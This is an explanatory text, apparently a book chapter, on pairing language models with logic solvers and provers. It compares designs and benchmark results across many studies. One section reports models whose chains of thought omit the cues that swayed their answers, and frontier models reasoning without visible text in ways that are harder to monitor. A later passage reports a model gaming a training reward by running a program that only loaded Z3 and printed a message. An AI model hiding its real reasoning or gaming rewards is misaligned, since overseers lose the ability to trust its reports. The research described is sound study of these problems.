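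Models trained to reason at length can also err in the opposite direction. Ozeki and colleagues collected inference patterns on which textbook logic and everyday judgement differ. In classical logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so "the Eiffel Tower is not in London" implies "if the Eiffel Tower is in London, Socrates was born in Greece". Almost nobody would reason like this, but the reasoning models nearly always accepted such arguments, and one justified its answer by rewriting the conditional as a formula. They also tended to accept that someone obliged to tell the truth is therefore obliged to tell the truth or lie. Asking them to judge by common sense helped only partly.

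The models' answers were right by the strict definition of entailment but wrong by the PASCAL definition, which depends on what people would typically infer. A user who switches from a prover to a reasoning model hoping for more humanlike judgements may therefore be disappointed.

### What a chain of thought leaves out

A chain of thought may not give the real reason for a model's answer. Researchers can test whether it does by adding a cue that should be irrelevant and comparing the answers with and without it. If the cue changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention it.

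*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models' explanations mention cues that influence their answers. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude were given a few solved multiple-choice questions in which the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions. In another, the prompt included the user's wrong guess at the answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' explanations defended the suggested answer on its merits. The researchers read 426 explanations of answers that followed a cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

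Those models hadn't been trained specifically to reason before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested two that had. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and selected the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both rates are much higher than one in 426, though the two studies used different cues. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

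Both studies used cues that a model can follow without writing anything down. This makes them a hard test for chains of thought, and the results may not carry over to problems with many steps. If a model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, its answer has to depend partly on that text. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models now solve more hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, the maths problems that GPT-6 Astra solved this way would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for those that earlier models solved.

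An incomplete explanation can still be useful. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading models' reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour misses some of it, as every known oversight method does, but is promising enough to invest in. Reading a chain of thought can also help check an inference. If it includes the false step that every document is a certificate, a reader has good reason to distrust the argument, even if the model would have given the same answer without that step. Finding no suspicious step is much weaker evidence in the argument's favour.

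Readers can also test whether the model relied on a premise, without trusting its explanation, by removing the sentence about the algebra exam and asking again. If the model still answers that Mia received a certificate, it wasn't relying on that premise, whatever explanation it gave. Deleting an axiom and rerunning a prover is the same kind of test, but the result is easier to interpret. Removing a sentence from a prompt changes the context for every other sentence, and the answer may change for that reason alone.

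A proof, like a model's explanation, can omit something that influenced the answer. For example, a prompt asking for formulas might contain the remark that a professor thinks Mia received no certificate. If the remark leads the model to mistranslate a premise so that this conclusion follows, the prover will return a valid proof of it. The proof will list every formula it used, but not the remark that caused the mistranslation.

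## Dividing the work between a learned model and a prover

Anyone who combines a language model with a prover has to decide which of them translates the text, which does the reasoning and which determines the final answer. The language model translates in nearly all recent systems, so they differ mainly in the other two choices, which also determine what a user can check afterwards.

### The model translates and the solver reasons

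In the most common design, the model writes formulas, a solver computes a result from them, and the result becomes the answer. Logic-LM, by Pan and colleagues, has a fixed solver for each kind of problem: Pyke for simple if-then rules, Prover9 for first-order logic, a constraint solver for ordering puzzles and Z3 for law school puzzles. In the final step, a fixed rule can usually turn the solver's output into one of the answer options. But for a puzzle about the ages of three vehicles, the output is a list of positions, and a language model may have to turn that into "the convertible is the oldest".

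If the solver rejects the formulas, Logic-LM can repeatedly prompt the model to revise them, using the error messages and some examples of common mistakes and their corrections. If the model still has no usable formulas, it answers with an ordinary chain of thought.

These results are from 2023, using GPT-4 without the repair loop. PrOntoQA consists of generated questions about fictional characters, and LogicalDeduction consists of ordering puzzles.

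| Collection | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Formulas accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 77.4% | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% |
| FOLIO | 69.1% | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% |
| LogicalDeduction | 71.3% | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% |
| AR-LSAT | 33.3% | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% |

Logic-LM beat chain of thought on four of the five datasets. It did much worse on PrOntoQA, although the solver accepted every formalization, so the formulas must often have been wrong. Its advantage on ProofWriter grew with the length of the proof, from 7.1% on problems that need no chaining of rules to 39.4% on the deepest ones. A longer proof takes a solver little extra computation, and the model's translation task stays about the same.

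The solver contributed roughly 20 of the 43 percentage points in Logic-LM's AR-LSAT score. It accepted about a third of the formalizations and got 60% of those right. The other 23 points came from the chain of thought that Logic-LM falls back on when the solver rejects a formalization. Users of such a system need to know which answers are backed by a derivation.

On FOLIO, the repair loop raised GPT-4's execution rate from 79.9% to 85.8%, but execution accuracy fell slightly, from 80.4% to 79.9%. Later work on error messages found the same limits.

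LINC discards formalizations with syntax errors and takes a vote among the rest, with no repair loop or fallback. With GPT-4, it answered 98.3% of the ProofWriter problems correctly, 26 points more than chain of thought. On FOLIO, it scored 72.5% and chain of thought scored 75.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The smallest model, StarCoder+, gained the most on FOLIO, going from 41.8% to 56.0%.

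Olausson and colleagues also ran a control in which the model wrote formulas but then predicted the answer itself. This did not seem to work better than answering directly, so the improvement came from the prover, and little or none of it came from writing the problem in logic.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a third system of this kind, SatLM, as an alternative to having a model write a program that computes the answer. Suppose Mia passed twice as many exams as Leo and together they passed nine. A program has to contain the method, which is to divide nine by three and double the result. SatLM's model writes only the conditions, mia = 2 × leo and mia + leo = 9, and specifies mia as the value to find. The solver then works out that mia = 6. Ye and colleagues reported a 23% improvement over program writing on a difficult set of arithmetic word problems, and Logic-LM uses SatLM's format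 for its law school puzzles.

In all three systems, the solver determines the answer whenever it accepts the formulas, and anyone can rerun that step. The only opaque step is the model's choice of formulas.

### Where LINC and a chain of thought go wrong

GPT-4 had similar overall scores on FOLIO with LINC and with chain-of-thought prompting, but made very different mistakes. LINC answered "Uncertain" to 57% of the problems, compared with 41% for chain of thought. Its "True" and "False" answers were right more often (93% versus 81%), but it correctly identified only 60% of the conclusions that were true or false, compared with 75% for chain of thought.

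Olausson and colleagues explain this by noting that translation often loses information from the text but rarely adds any. In one problem, the model translated the description of Heinrich Schmidt as a Nazi German politician into the single predicate NaziGermanPolitician, so the prover could not conclude that he was German and answered "Uncertain".

A chain of thought can go wrong in the deduction itself. One problem states that international students with an F1 visa who want to work in the US must apply for one of two permits, CPT or OPT, and that Mike, an international student, needs to apply for CPT. GPT-4 concluded that Mike has an F1 visa. This reverses the rule, since students with other visas might need the permit too, and a prover cannot make that inference. Chains of thought also failed, either at the start or partway through, when the route to the conclusion was complicated.

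Of 182 problems, LINC failed on 29 that the chain of thought solved, the chain of thought failed on 24 that LINC solved, and both failed on 21. Sixteen of those 21 were ambiguous or faulty. A system that picked the right answer whenever either method produced it would have scored 88%, well above either one. But this is an upper limit, because nobody has such a system. The numbers also come from one model on one small collection of problems.

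### The model reasons in words and a prover checks it

In another design, the language model produces the answer and writes its reasoning in ordinary language. A model then translates that reasoning into formulas, and the prover checks whether the conclusion follows from the stated premises.

Pei, Du and Jin (2025), in *FoVer*, built a system that does this for text from any source. A language model picks out the premises and the conclusion and writes them as Python code for Z3. It also writes definitions, such as the condition that two people can't hold the same position, and any common knowledge that the argument leaves unstated. A fixed program then takes over:

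1. It tests whether the claims from the text can all be true together, and reports an error if they can't.
2. It adds the definitions and removes any that cause a contradiction.
3. It adds the common knowledge, and reports an error if this causes a contradiction.
4. It rejects the code if the conclusion simply appears among the definitions or the common knowledge.
5. It tests the conclusion and its negation against everything that remains.

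Pei and colleagues tried this on reasoning that language models had written for two question sets, using 120 pieces from each. Human annotators had judged whether each piece was logically correct. The table compares FoVer with asking the same model for a direct verdict.

| Questions | Model | Direct verdict | FoVer | Code that ran | Right when it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | GPT-4o | 55.0% | 74.2% | 80.8% | 91.8% |
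| MuSiQue | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 78.3% | 92.5% | 84.7% |
| StrategyQA | GPT-4o | 79.2% | 59.2% | 71.7% | 82.6% |
| StrategyQA | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.8% | 68.3% | 82.5% | 82.8% |

FoVer did better on MuSiQue, whose questions ask for concrete facts, than on StrategyQA, whose questions are more abstract. One piece of reasoning in StrategyQA contains the phrase "longer than every number discovered in Pi", which is hard to write as a formula. Many of the failures came from code that gave a predicate the wrong type of argument.

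Adding common knowledge raised Claude's score on StrategyQA from 53.3% to 68.3%. But it also weakens the check, because the translating model can add any premise that would make a bad argument valid. Suppose the reasoning is "Leo received a certificate, so he passed an exam". If the model adds the "common knowledge" that everyone with a certificate passed an exam, the argument becomes valid and FoVer accepts it. Step 4 catches an added premise only if it copies the conclusion, so a user has to read the added premises to notice the problem.

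*Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) used a prover to improve the reasoning as well as check it. The system starts with a pair of texts and an explanation of why one entails the other. For example, "Mia received a certificate" entails "Mia received a document" because a certificate is a document. The model translates the texts and the explanation into formal logic, and a proof assistant tries to prove the conclusion. If the proof fails, the system reports the failed step to the model, which revises the explanation and tries again.

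Their follow-up, *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, addresses four weaknesses: meaning lost in translation, syntax errors, poorly constructed proofs and the model's difficulty interpreting the prover's feedback. It improved explanation refinement over the previous best system by 29.5% on a dataset of caption pairs and by 51.5% and 41.3% on two datasets of school science questions, and it needed far fewer rounds.

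When refinement succeeds, the translated version of the final explanation entails the conclusion. The explanation may still be false, and refinement can introduce false statements, because the loop ends with any statement strong enough to complete the proof. Success also doesn't show how the model originally reached its answer, since the explanation may have changed several times while the answer stayed fixed.

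*VeriCoT*, a more recent system, checks a chain of thought one step at a time. It formalizes each step and identifies the premises that support it, which can come from the source text, common sense or earlier steps. A solver then tests whether the step follows from them. Unlike a single verdict, this lets a reader distinguish an invalid step from a valid one that rests on a doubtful premise.

### The prover searches and asks the model for missing pieces

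Logic-LM and LINC translate the whole text before the solver starts. In *SymBa*, by Jinu Lee and Wonseok Hwang (2024), the solver runs the search from the beginning and calls the language model only when it cannot continue.

The search works backwards from the conclusion. For Mia, the first goal is to show that she received a certificate. The solver has no formulas yet, so it queries the model for a fact or rule in the text that could establish this. The model finds the sentence about students who passed an exam and translates it into a formula. The solver checks that the formula is well formed and that its conclusion matches the goal, then adds it. The solver must now show that Mia is a student, that something is an exam and that she passed it. It works through these goals in the same way until it has a complete proof or no options left.

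One advantage of starting the search from Mia's certificate is that irrelevant sentences, like those in the experiment with added noise, don't need formulas. Mismatched names are also less likely, because the model translates each sentence for a particular goal. If the goal is Exam(y) and the model produces AlgebraExam(a), the solver can immediately reject the formula because it doesn't match.

ccg2lambda uses a similar arrangement when it looks up word relations for a stalled proof, but its parser has already translated the sentences by then. In SymBa, the model supplies the formulas for the text itself.

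The solver determines the final result, and a finished proof is valid relative to the formulas it contains. But the proof doesn't show how the model searched the text. If the model overlooks a relevant sentence, the proof fails with no record of the omission. The solver also accepts an invented fact if it fits the goal, because a formula's form doesn't show whether the text supports it. Invented facts may be a greater danger here than in LINC, because the request shows the model exactly what would complete the proof.

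### A router chooses the component

Provers and learned models tend to fail on different problems, so a system can try to send each problem to whichever will handle it better. Kalouli, Crouch and de Paiva (2020) did this in *Hy-NLI*. Their system learns to recognize whether a pair of sentences is linguistically challenging. If it is, a symbolic component decides the answer, using rules about words and phrases similar to LangPro's. Otherwise, a neural network such as BERT decides.

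Routing uses each component where it is strongest, but it gives users readable steps for only some answers. The router is itself a trained classifier, so its choice of component is as hard to explain as any other prediction. If it sends a deceptive pair to the network, the rules that would have caught the mistake never run.

In Logic-LM, a developer decides in advance which solver suits a collection of problems. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to divide the input into separate questions, label each with a type of reasoning, and extract the parts that the corresponding solver needs. The system then calls Pyke, Prover9, Z3 or the constraint solver MiniZinc. Each solver has its own prompt for writing formulas, and a model turns the result back into an answer.

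The test set mixed problems from five collections, including one about matching patients to clinical trials. GPT-4o chose the expected solver 98% of the time, and the whole system got 92.1% of the problems right. When the system chose solvers at random, accuracy fell to 29.0%. GPT-4o without a solver reached 65.1%, or 75.1% when the prompt included the router's label.

The high routing accuracy may not carry over to ordinary requests. Each collection covered only one type of reasoning, and all its problems followed a template, so the model could have recognized the collection's style. Routing was also less reliable on short puzzles, which contain fewer clues to their type. The router also always picks a solver, even when answering without one would work better. On FOLIO, for example, the solver route scored 69.1%, while GPT-4o answering directly with the router's label scored 76.0%.

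Dividing a longer input is another weak point. When Xu, Beckmann and colleagues put three problems into one prompt, the system got all three right 54.4% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the best method without solvers. But if the system had handled the three problems as well as it handled single ones, it should have scored about 78%.

### The model imitates a proof

A system can also keep the formulas but drop the external solver. *Faithful Logical Reasoning via Symbolic Chain-of-Thought*, by Xu, Fei and colleagues, describes SymbCoT, which prompts the same language model to act as a translator that writes the formulas, a planner that divides the problem into steps, a solver that carries them out and a verifier that checks the translation and the steps.

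SymbCoT has an advantage over a prover because the model has the original sentences as well as the formulas. If the formulas omit the fact that the algebra exam is an exam, the model can still find it in the text and continue, whereas a prover would stop. A missing bracket also never causes SymbCoT to fail on a problem. With GPT-4, it scored higher than Logic-LM on all five collections in the table above. The margin was 16 points on PrOntoQA, four on FOLIO and less than one on AR-LSAT. With GPT-3.5, it scored lower than Logic-LM on FOLIO.

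Writing in logic can discourage loose reasoning. In one problem, the premises were that someone from Belgium was in a six-way tie at a golf tournament, and that a player named Descampe was from Belgium and on the leaderboard. An ordinary chain of thought concluded that Descampe was in the tie. SymbCoT wrote the first premise with ∃, as a statement about some unnamed person, and correctly answered that it was unknown whether Descampe was in the tie.

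However, the output only looks like a proof. Suppose the model is given "if Passed(leo, e) then Received(leo, c)" and writes "Received(leo, c), therefore by modus ponens Passed(leo, e)". Modus ponens allows a step from "if A then B" and A to B, but this line goes from B to A. It still uses the same symbols and cites a rule just as a correct line would. A prover can't produce such a line, but a language model can because it predicts each line as text, including the name of the rule.

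The formulas and steps are all readable, but how the model got from one line to the next is as opaque as in any chain of thought. The verifier doesn't change this. It does catch some mistakes, since removing it lowered accuracy on FOLIO from 83.3% to 76.5%, though it made no difference on ProofWriter. But the verifier is the same model making another prediction, so it may accept a wrong step that it wrote itself. *SymStep* (2026) makes this objection to an earlier system in which a model checked its own steps.

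In LINC's control experiment, writing formulas and then predicting the answer didn't help, which is another reason for caution. SymbCoT adds planning and step-by-step deduction, which probably account for much of the difference. *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025) simplifies the idea further by putting symbols into the worked examples of a single prompt and leaving all the reasoning to the model. The symbols make the steps easier to analyse. Because they are formal, someone could also pass them to a real checker, but without that check nothing guarantees that the steps are correct.

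### The solver only trains the model

A solver can also help train a model that then answers without it. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, used Z3 to train small language models on logic puzzles. Their method, SPRING, uses reinforcement learning. The model produces several attempts at each puzzle, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the higher-scoring ones.

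The model first translates the clues into formulas. It then writes each reasoning step both in words and as a formula, and finally gives a solution. Z3 sorts the steps by their logical status. In a puzzle about three houses, two clues are that Bob lives where people drink tea and that the person in house 2 drinks tea.

- A *valid* step follows from the clues and the general rules of the puzzle, for example that Bob lives in house 2.
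- A *novel* step is valid, doesn't repeat a clue, and doesn't already follow from the earlier steps and the general rules.
- A *contradictory* step conflicts with the clues, the rules or the earlier steps, for example that Bob lives in house 3.

Without the novelty condition, a model could collect rewards by restating facts it has already established. The condition also excludes steps that follow from those facts and the puzzle's rules. If the model has established that Bob lives in house 2 and that Alice doesn't live in house 3, the step "Alice lives in house 1" earns no novelty reward, because it follows from those two facts and the rule of one person per house. To earn the reward, the model has to derive something new from the clues.

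When the translated clues are consistent, the total reward for an attempt is:

reward = base + (0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy) × process

base = 0.15 × parsed + 0.10 × format + 0.60 × accuracy

process = 0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency − 0.15 × contradiction

"Parsed" and "format" reward output that a program can read, and "consistency" rewards steps that are compatible with the final solution. The answer still counts for more than the reasoning, since an attempt with perfect steps and a wrong solution earns at most 0.60, while a readable attempt with the right solution earns 0.85 before any credit for its steps.

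One four-billion-parameter model solved 73.7% of grid puzzles when trained with SPRING, compared with 67.3% under the better of two methods that rewarded the answer but not the reasoning. Without SPRING's novelty reward, the model solved 61.4%, and its correct solutions averaged 35 steps instead of 22.

Z3 found 99% of the readable steps valid even in failed attempts. This is possible partly because Z3 takes its premises from the model's own translation of the clues. If the model misreads a clue, steps that follow from the misreading count as valid, and only the reward for the final answer discourages the mistake. Among the largest puzzles, 64% of attempts had consistent formulas but only 20% had the right solution.

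SPRING does not use the solver, Z3, after training. A user receives steps that resemble those Z3 approved, but no proof that these particular steps are valid. The user could run a solver on the formulas in these steps, which would turn SPRING into a system with a checker. Without that check, the training record is statistical evidence about the model, like a test score.

### Guarantees and typical failures

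In the table, "valid" always means valid relative to the formulas, which a language model wrote in every design except Hy-NLI.

| Design | Last word | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model translates, solver reasons (Logic-LM, LINC, SatLM) | Solver, or the model after a fallback | The solver's answer follows from the formulas | Lost information leads to "unknown", or the solver rejects the formulas |
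| Model reasons, prover checks (FoVer, explanation refinement, VeriCoT) | Model on the answer, prover on the argument | The approved argument is valid | An added premise makes a bad argument valid |
| Prover searches, model supplies pieces (SymBa) | Prover | Every finished proof is valid | The model overlooks a sentence or invents a fact that fits the goal |
| Router chooses between rules and a network (Hy-NLI) | The chosen component | Explicit rules support the answer, but only on the symbolic route | A hard problem goes to the network |
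| Router chooses a solver (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues) | The chosen solver | The solver's result follows from the formulas | The system divides the input wrongly or picks an unsuitable solver |
| Model imitates a proof (SymbCoT) | Model | None | An invalid step looks like a valid one, and the model's own check misses it |
| Solver only in training (SPRING) | Model | None when the model is in use | Valid steps from a misread clue lead to a wrong answer |

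## When a prover still improves accuracy

In 2023, adding a solver raised GPT-4's accuracy on ProofWriter logic problems by 12 to 26 percentage points over chain of thought. This advantage almost disappeared with the models of 2025. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models…*, compared the two methods on four of these models and found average differences of less than one point, with the solver ahead on two models and behind on the other two.

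### Nearly equal on the old tests

The comparison covered 600 ProofWriter problems, 500 PrOntoQA problems and 300 LogicalDeduction puzzles. Each method got one attempt per problem. The chain-of-thought prompt contained only an instruction to think step by step, while the solver prompt included three worked examples. A fixed program then converted the model's formulas into the solver's notation, and if the solver rejected them, the system picked an answer at random. Wang and colleagues left out repair loops and voting to separate the solver's effect from that of extra attempts.

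| Model | ProofWriter: chain of thought | ProofWriter: solver | LogicalDeduction: chain of thought | LogicalDeduction: solver | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.4% | 98.7% | 100% | 99.7% | +0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.4% | 98.7% | 99.7% | 98.7% | −0.25 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 96.9% | 98.6% | 100% | 99.3% | +0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 98.7% | 100% | 99.6% | −0.13 |

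The averages include PrOntoQA, on which every model scored 100% with both methods. On ProofWriter, three of the four models had the same score with the solver, equivalent to eight wrong answers in 600. The pipeline probably fails on the same few problems whichever model writes the formulas. GPT-5 beat that score without a solver, reaching 99.6% when its prompt included worked examples.

A solver can barely improve accuracy on these tests. They are also old and public, and Wang and colleagues suspect that they may be too simple or too familiar to the models.

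### Longer proofs

ProofWriter and PrOntoQA stop at five reasoning steps, so Wang and colleagues generated new problems with up to 17. A program built a proof of the required length, and a language model turned its formulas into a short text. The first two columns of results give accuracy on all the problems. The last two exclude problems whose answer is "uncertain" and are calculated from the paper's accuracy for each label.

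| Steps | All: chain of thought | All: solver | True or false: chain of thought | True or false: solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95% | 96% | 93% | 94% |
| 3–5 | 90% | 91% | 83% | 85% |
| 6–9 | 79% | 84% | 67% | 75% |
| 10–13 | 67% | 75% | 51% | 63% |
| 14–17 | 59% | 74% | 36% | 57% |

From the shortest proofs to the longest, the solver route keeps 76.7% of its accuracy and chain of thought keeps 62.2%. Both figures overstate how well the methods handle long proofs, because about 40% of the longest problems have the answer "uncertain", which is also the natural answer when a method fails to find a proof. Both methods got at least 94% of these problems right at every length. When these problems are excluded, the solver route's lead at 14 to 17 steps grows from 14 points to 21, but the solver route still failed on more than two in five of the remaining problems.

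Wang and colleagues had four language models classify 169 of GPT-5's wrong answers to see how chains of thought fail. The models attributed 76% to faulty reasoning, such as an invalid step or a misread premise, and 18% to invented facts. The other 6% had empty or incoherent reasoning, which happened only on problems with more than five steps.

### Why the solver route also declines

A solver can easily handle a seventeen-step proof. Translating the sentences into formulas is the difficult part, because a longer proof usually needs more sentences, and their formulas have to fit together.

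In one of the longest problems, the question is whether a baker named Mason makes unfrosted cakes. The proof that he doesn't make them uses 23 of the text's 24 sentences. If a model got each sentence right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 23 right only 79% of the time.

The choice of predicates also causes trouble. According to the text, Mason does not measure ingredients, but the proof has to establish that he "measures precisely". If a model uses one predicate for both, the formulas contradict each other and the prover can derive any answer. Some rules also concern "a baker", although no sentence states that Mason is one. If the model writes Baker(x) into these rules, the prover can't apply them to him. Wang and colleagues' prompt told the model to leave out words like "baker", which is good advice for these problems but requires knowing in advance how the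 texts are written.

### More rules and irrelevant sentences

The solver's advantage also grew with the number of rules in a problem. On problems with the fewest rules, the solver scored 90.9% and chain of thought scored 89.0%. On problems with the most rules, the solver scored 75.7% and chain of thought scored 65.1%. Problems with many rules probably also tend to need long proofs, so this pattern may largely reflect the effect of proof length.

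Irrelevant sentences mattered less. Wang and colleagues took problems with six to nine steps and added copies of some of their facts and rules with other people's names, which hardly affected either method. They then added facts and rules that formed an unrelated line of argument. Between the lowest and highest levels of this noise, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 77.0% for chain of thought and from 86.7% to 83.7% for the solver route.

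Hoppe and colleagues found that noise hurt the prover approach more, but they used weaker models, and the sentences they added were unrelated to the problem. Wang and colleagues' distractors have the same form as the real premises, so a model that can translate the premises can also translate the distractors.

It is hard to tell how far the results on long proofs apply to ordinary text. Wang and colleagues call the solver's advantage an upper bound because the problems began as formulas and are easy to turn back into formulas. But the experiment may also have understated the advantage. It did not use repair loops or voting, which might have helped the solver route more than chain of thought. The researchers also discarded any problem on which a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver, which probably removed some that were hard for chain of thought.

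### Model size

If the model only has to translate problems into formulas, a smaller one might be enough. Wang and colleagues tested open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Those with up to 4 billion often wrote formulas that the solver rejected. In larger models, most of the remaining errors were in the meaning of the formulas. Two small versions of DeepSeek-R1 produced almost no usable formulas because they kept trying to solve the problems in words.

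Wang and colleagues conclude that models with 14 to 32 billion parameters come close to GPT-5 when they use a solver. Their scores for three smaller models, which count rejected formulas too, support this only in part:

| Model | ProofWriter: chain of thought | ProofWriter: solver | PrOntoQA: chain of thought | PrOntoQA: solver | LogicalDeduction: chain of thought | LogicalDeduction: solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
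| Qwen3-32B | 90.2% | 95.0% | 95.6% | 97.6% | 86.3% | 96.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 80.5% | 88.8% | 98.8% | 89.6% | 89.0% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.8% | 45.0% | 99.6% | 59.0% | 98.0% | 74.0% |

Qwen3-32B gained on all three collections and came close to GPT-5. Gemma3-27B gained on one and lost on two. GPT-5-nano could solve nearly everything in words, but its ProofWriter score with the solver was not far above the 33% expected from guessing, so a model can evidently reason well and still be bad at writing formulas.

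In *The Bicameral Model* (2026), a small model given instructions for using Z3 made no successful query in 1,000 logic puzzles and solved 24.6% of them, compared with 37.5% for a model without the instructions. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026), models wrote rules for answering questions about scenes. Some smaller models failed because they couldn't call the tools correctly. GPT-5 called them correctly, and most of its failures were questions for which its rules gave no answer.

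### Puzzles that need search

The type of problem matters as well as its length. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on arithmetic problems, school science and ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 Zebra puzzles. A Zebra puzzle describes a row of houses and gives clues about who lives in each, what they drink and so on. The solver route used programs in Prolog, a logic programming language, or in Python with a library for constraints or equations. Where He and Wang tried both languages, the table shows the better result.

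| Problems | Chain of thought | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles, all | 28.2% | 71.7% |
| Zebra puzzles, hard | 8.9% | 62.1% |
| Arithmetic with large numbers | 69.1% | 78.0% |
| Arithmetic with an input missing | 90.3% | 87.8% |
| School science (EntailmentBank) | 81.8% | 27.4% |

Zebra puzzles suit a solver because they need backtracking. Six houses allow 720 arrangements of the drinks, and six such features allow about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ combined arrangements. A solver tries a value, works out what follows, and undoes the choice if it conflicts with a clue. A language model doing this has to write out every failed attempt and keep track of which assumptions still stand. He and Wang observed that models tended to deduce what they could directly from the clues instead of trying values.

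The solver route still needs a good translation of every clue, and it solved only 12.5% of the puzzles with six houses and six features. It also depended on a worked example that turned each sentence into a constraint. Without one, GPT-4o often wrote a program to do the reasoning itself, and the best score fell to 38.1%. Retries made much less difference. He and Wang allowed up to ten after syntax errors, but on medium-sized puzzles the Python version scored 84% with either one attempt or ten.

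On school science problems, the order reverses, and the Prolog version trails by 54 points. These problems require little search, but they depend on facts and word meanings that the text doesn't state, so the formulas lack premises the proof needs. The gap probably overstates the difficulty, because He and Wang gave no worked example for this collection. On the Zebra puzzles, adding one raised the Prolog version's score from 28.9% to 58.8%.

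### A parser without a language model

A pipeline doesn't need a language model if the texts are uniform enough. Alkhairy, Homer and O'Connor (2025), in *A Semantic Parsing Algorithm to Solve Linear Ordering Problems*, wrote a parser for the BIG-bench logical deduction puzzles, the source of the LogicalDeduction collection. In a typical puzzle, the truck is the newest of three vehicles, the sedan is older than the convertible, and the solver must find the second-newest.

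Their program first finds each sentence's grammatical structure with a standard parser. A table then maps phrases to a few ordering predicates, so "newer than" and "to the right of" both become "after". The program combines the words' meanings much as ccg2lambda does. For the example, this gives last(truck) and before(sedan, convertible). Prolog works out the only possible order and tests each answer option against it.

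The program solved all 1,500 puzzles. GPT-4 solved 67%, from 93% of those with three objects down to 57% of those with seven. However, its prompt asked only for the number of the right option. The 2025 models in Wang and colleagues' study used chain of thought and solved between 99.7% and 100% of their 300 LogicalDeduction puzzles, so the program's advantage in accuracy has gone.

Its perfect score is also weak evidence of how well it would handle other texts. A program generated the puzzles, which contain no pronouns, and the parser allows only one meaning per word. Alkhairy and colleagues drew the phrase table from 10% of the data, added more phrases from general knowledge, and tested the parser on the whole collection. A puzzle with a comparison missing from the table, such as "outlived", would need a new entry.

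### Newer models

Later tests suggest that solvers are now needed mainly for harder problems. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write programs for solvers such as Z3. It compared this model with larger ones on SAT-Bench, a set of puzzles about whether a group of conditions can all be true together, and on Enigmata, which has 36 kinds of puzzle.

| Model | SAT-Bench | Enigmata |
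|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.0% | 70.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 14.1% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained to use solvers | 97.2% | 59.9% |

The small model leads on SAT-Bench partly because Sun and Meel had trained it on 1,575 puzzles from the same collection. Before training, it scored 14.1%, mostly because fewer than a fifth of its answers were in a format that a program could read. The large models stayed well ahead on Enigmata, which was not part of the training.

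Training rewarded the model partly for writing formulas that Z3 found equivalent to the correct ones. Without this reward, the model sometimes earned the reward for using a solver by running a program that only loaded Z3 and printed a message. The share of equivalent formulas fell from 94.0% to 80.6%, while accuracy fell only from 97.2% to 91.2%, so measuring accuracy alone would miss much of the decline in the formulas.

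Large models also gain from tools on hard combinatorial problems. *MathConstraint* (2026) reports that access to tools raised accuracy from 66.9% to 80.9% for GPT-5.5, from 51.7% to 72.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 18.5% to 70.5% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. But the models could run any Python code, and 60% of Claude 4.6 Sonnet's calls were loops that tried one possibility after another. Much of the benefit therefore came from searching by computer, whether or not the search used a logic solver.

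Tools also help the strongest models that have been tested with and without them. In *The Endless Exam* (2026), which asks for mathematical constructions and scores their quality, code and web access raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 91.9 to 143.2 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 69.8 to 180.1. GPT-6 Astra produced a valid construction for all 69 problems even without tools, so the tools improved only the quality of its constructions. This task is quite different from deciding whether a text entails a conclusion, and tests of late-2026 models on entailment, with and without a prover, are hard to find.

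Accuracy also depends on how a problem is worded. *AlgoPilot* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a system that chooses between reasoning in words, ordinary code and three kinds of solver. Paraphrasing the test problems lowered accuracy from 64.6% to 50.7% on logical constraint problems, but by about three points or less on coding, verbal reasoning and planning. The system chose the same method for 98% of the paraphrases as for the original problems, so most of the loss must have come from carrying the method out. It runs on an eight-billion-parameter model, and a larger one might lose less accuracy when problems are reworded.

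### Cost and speed

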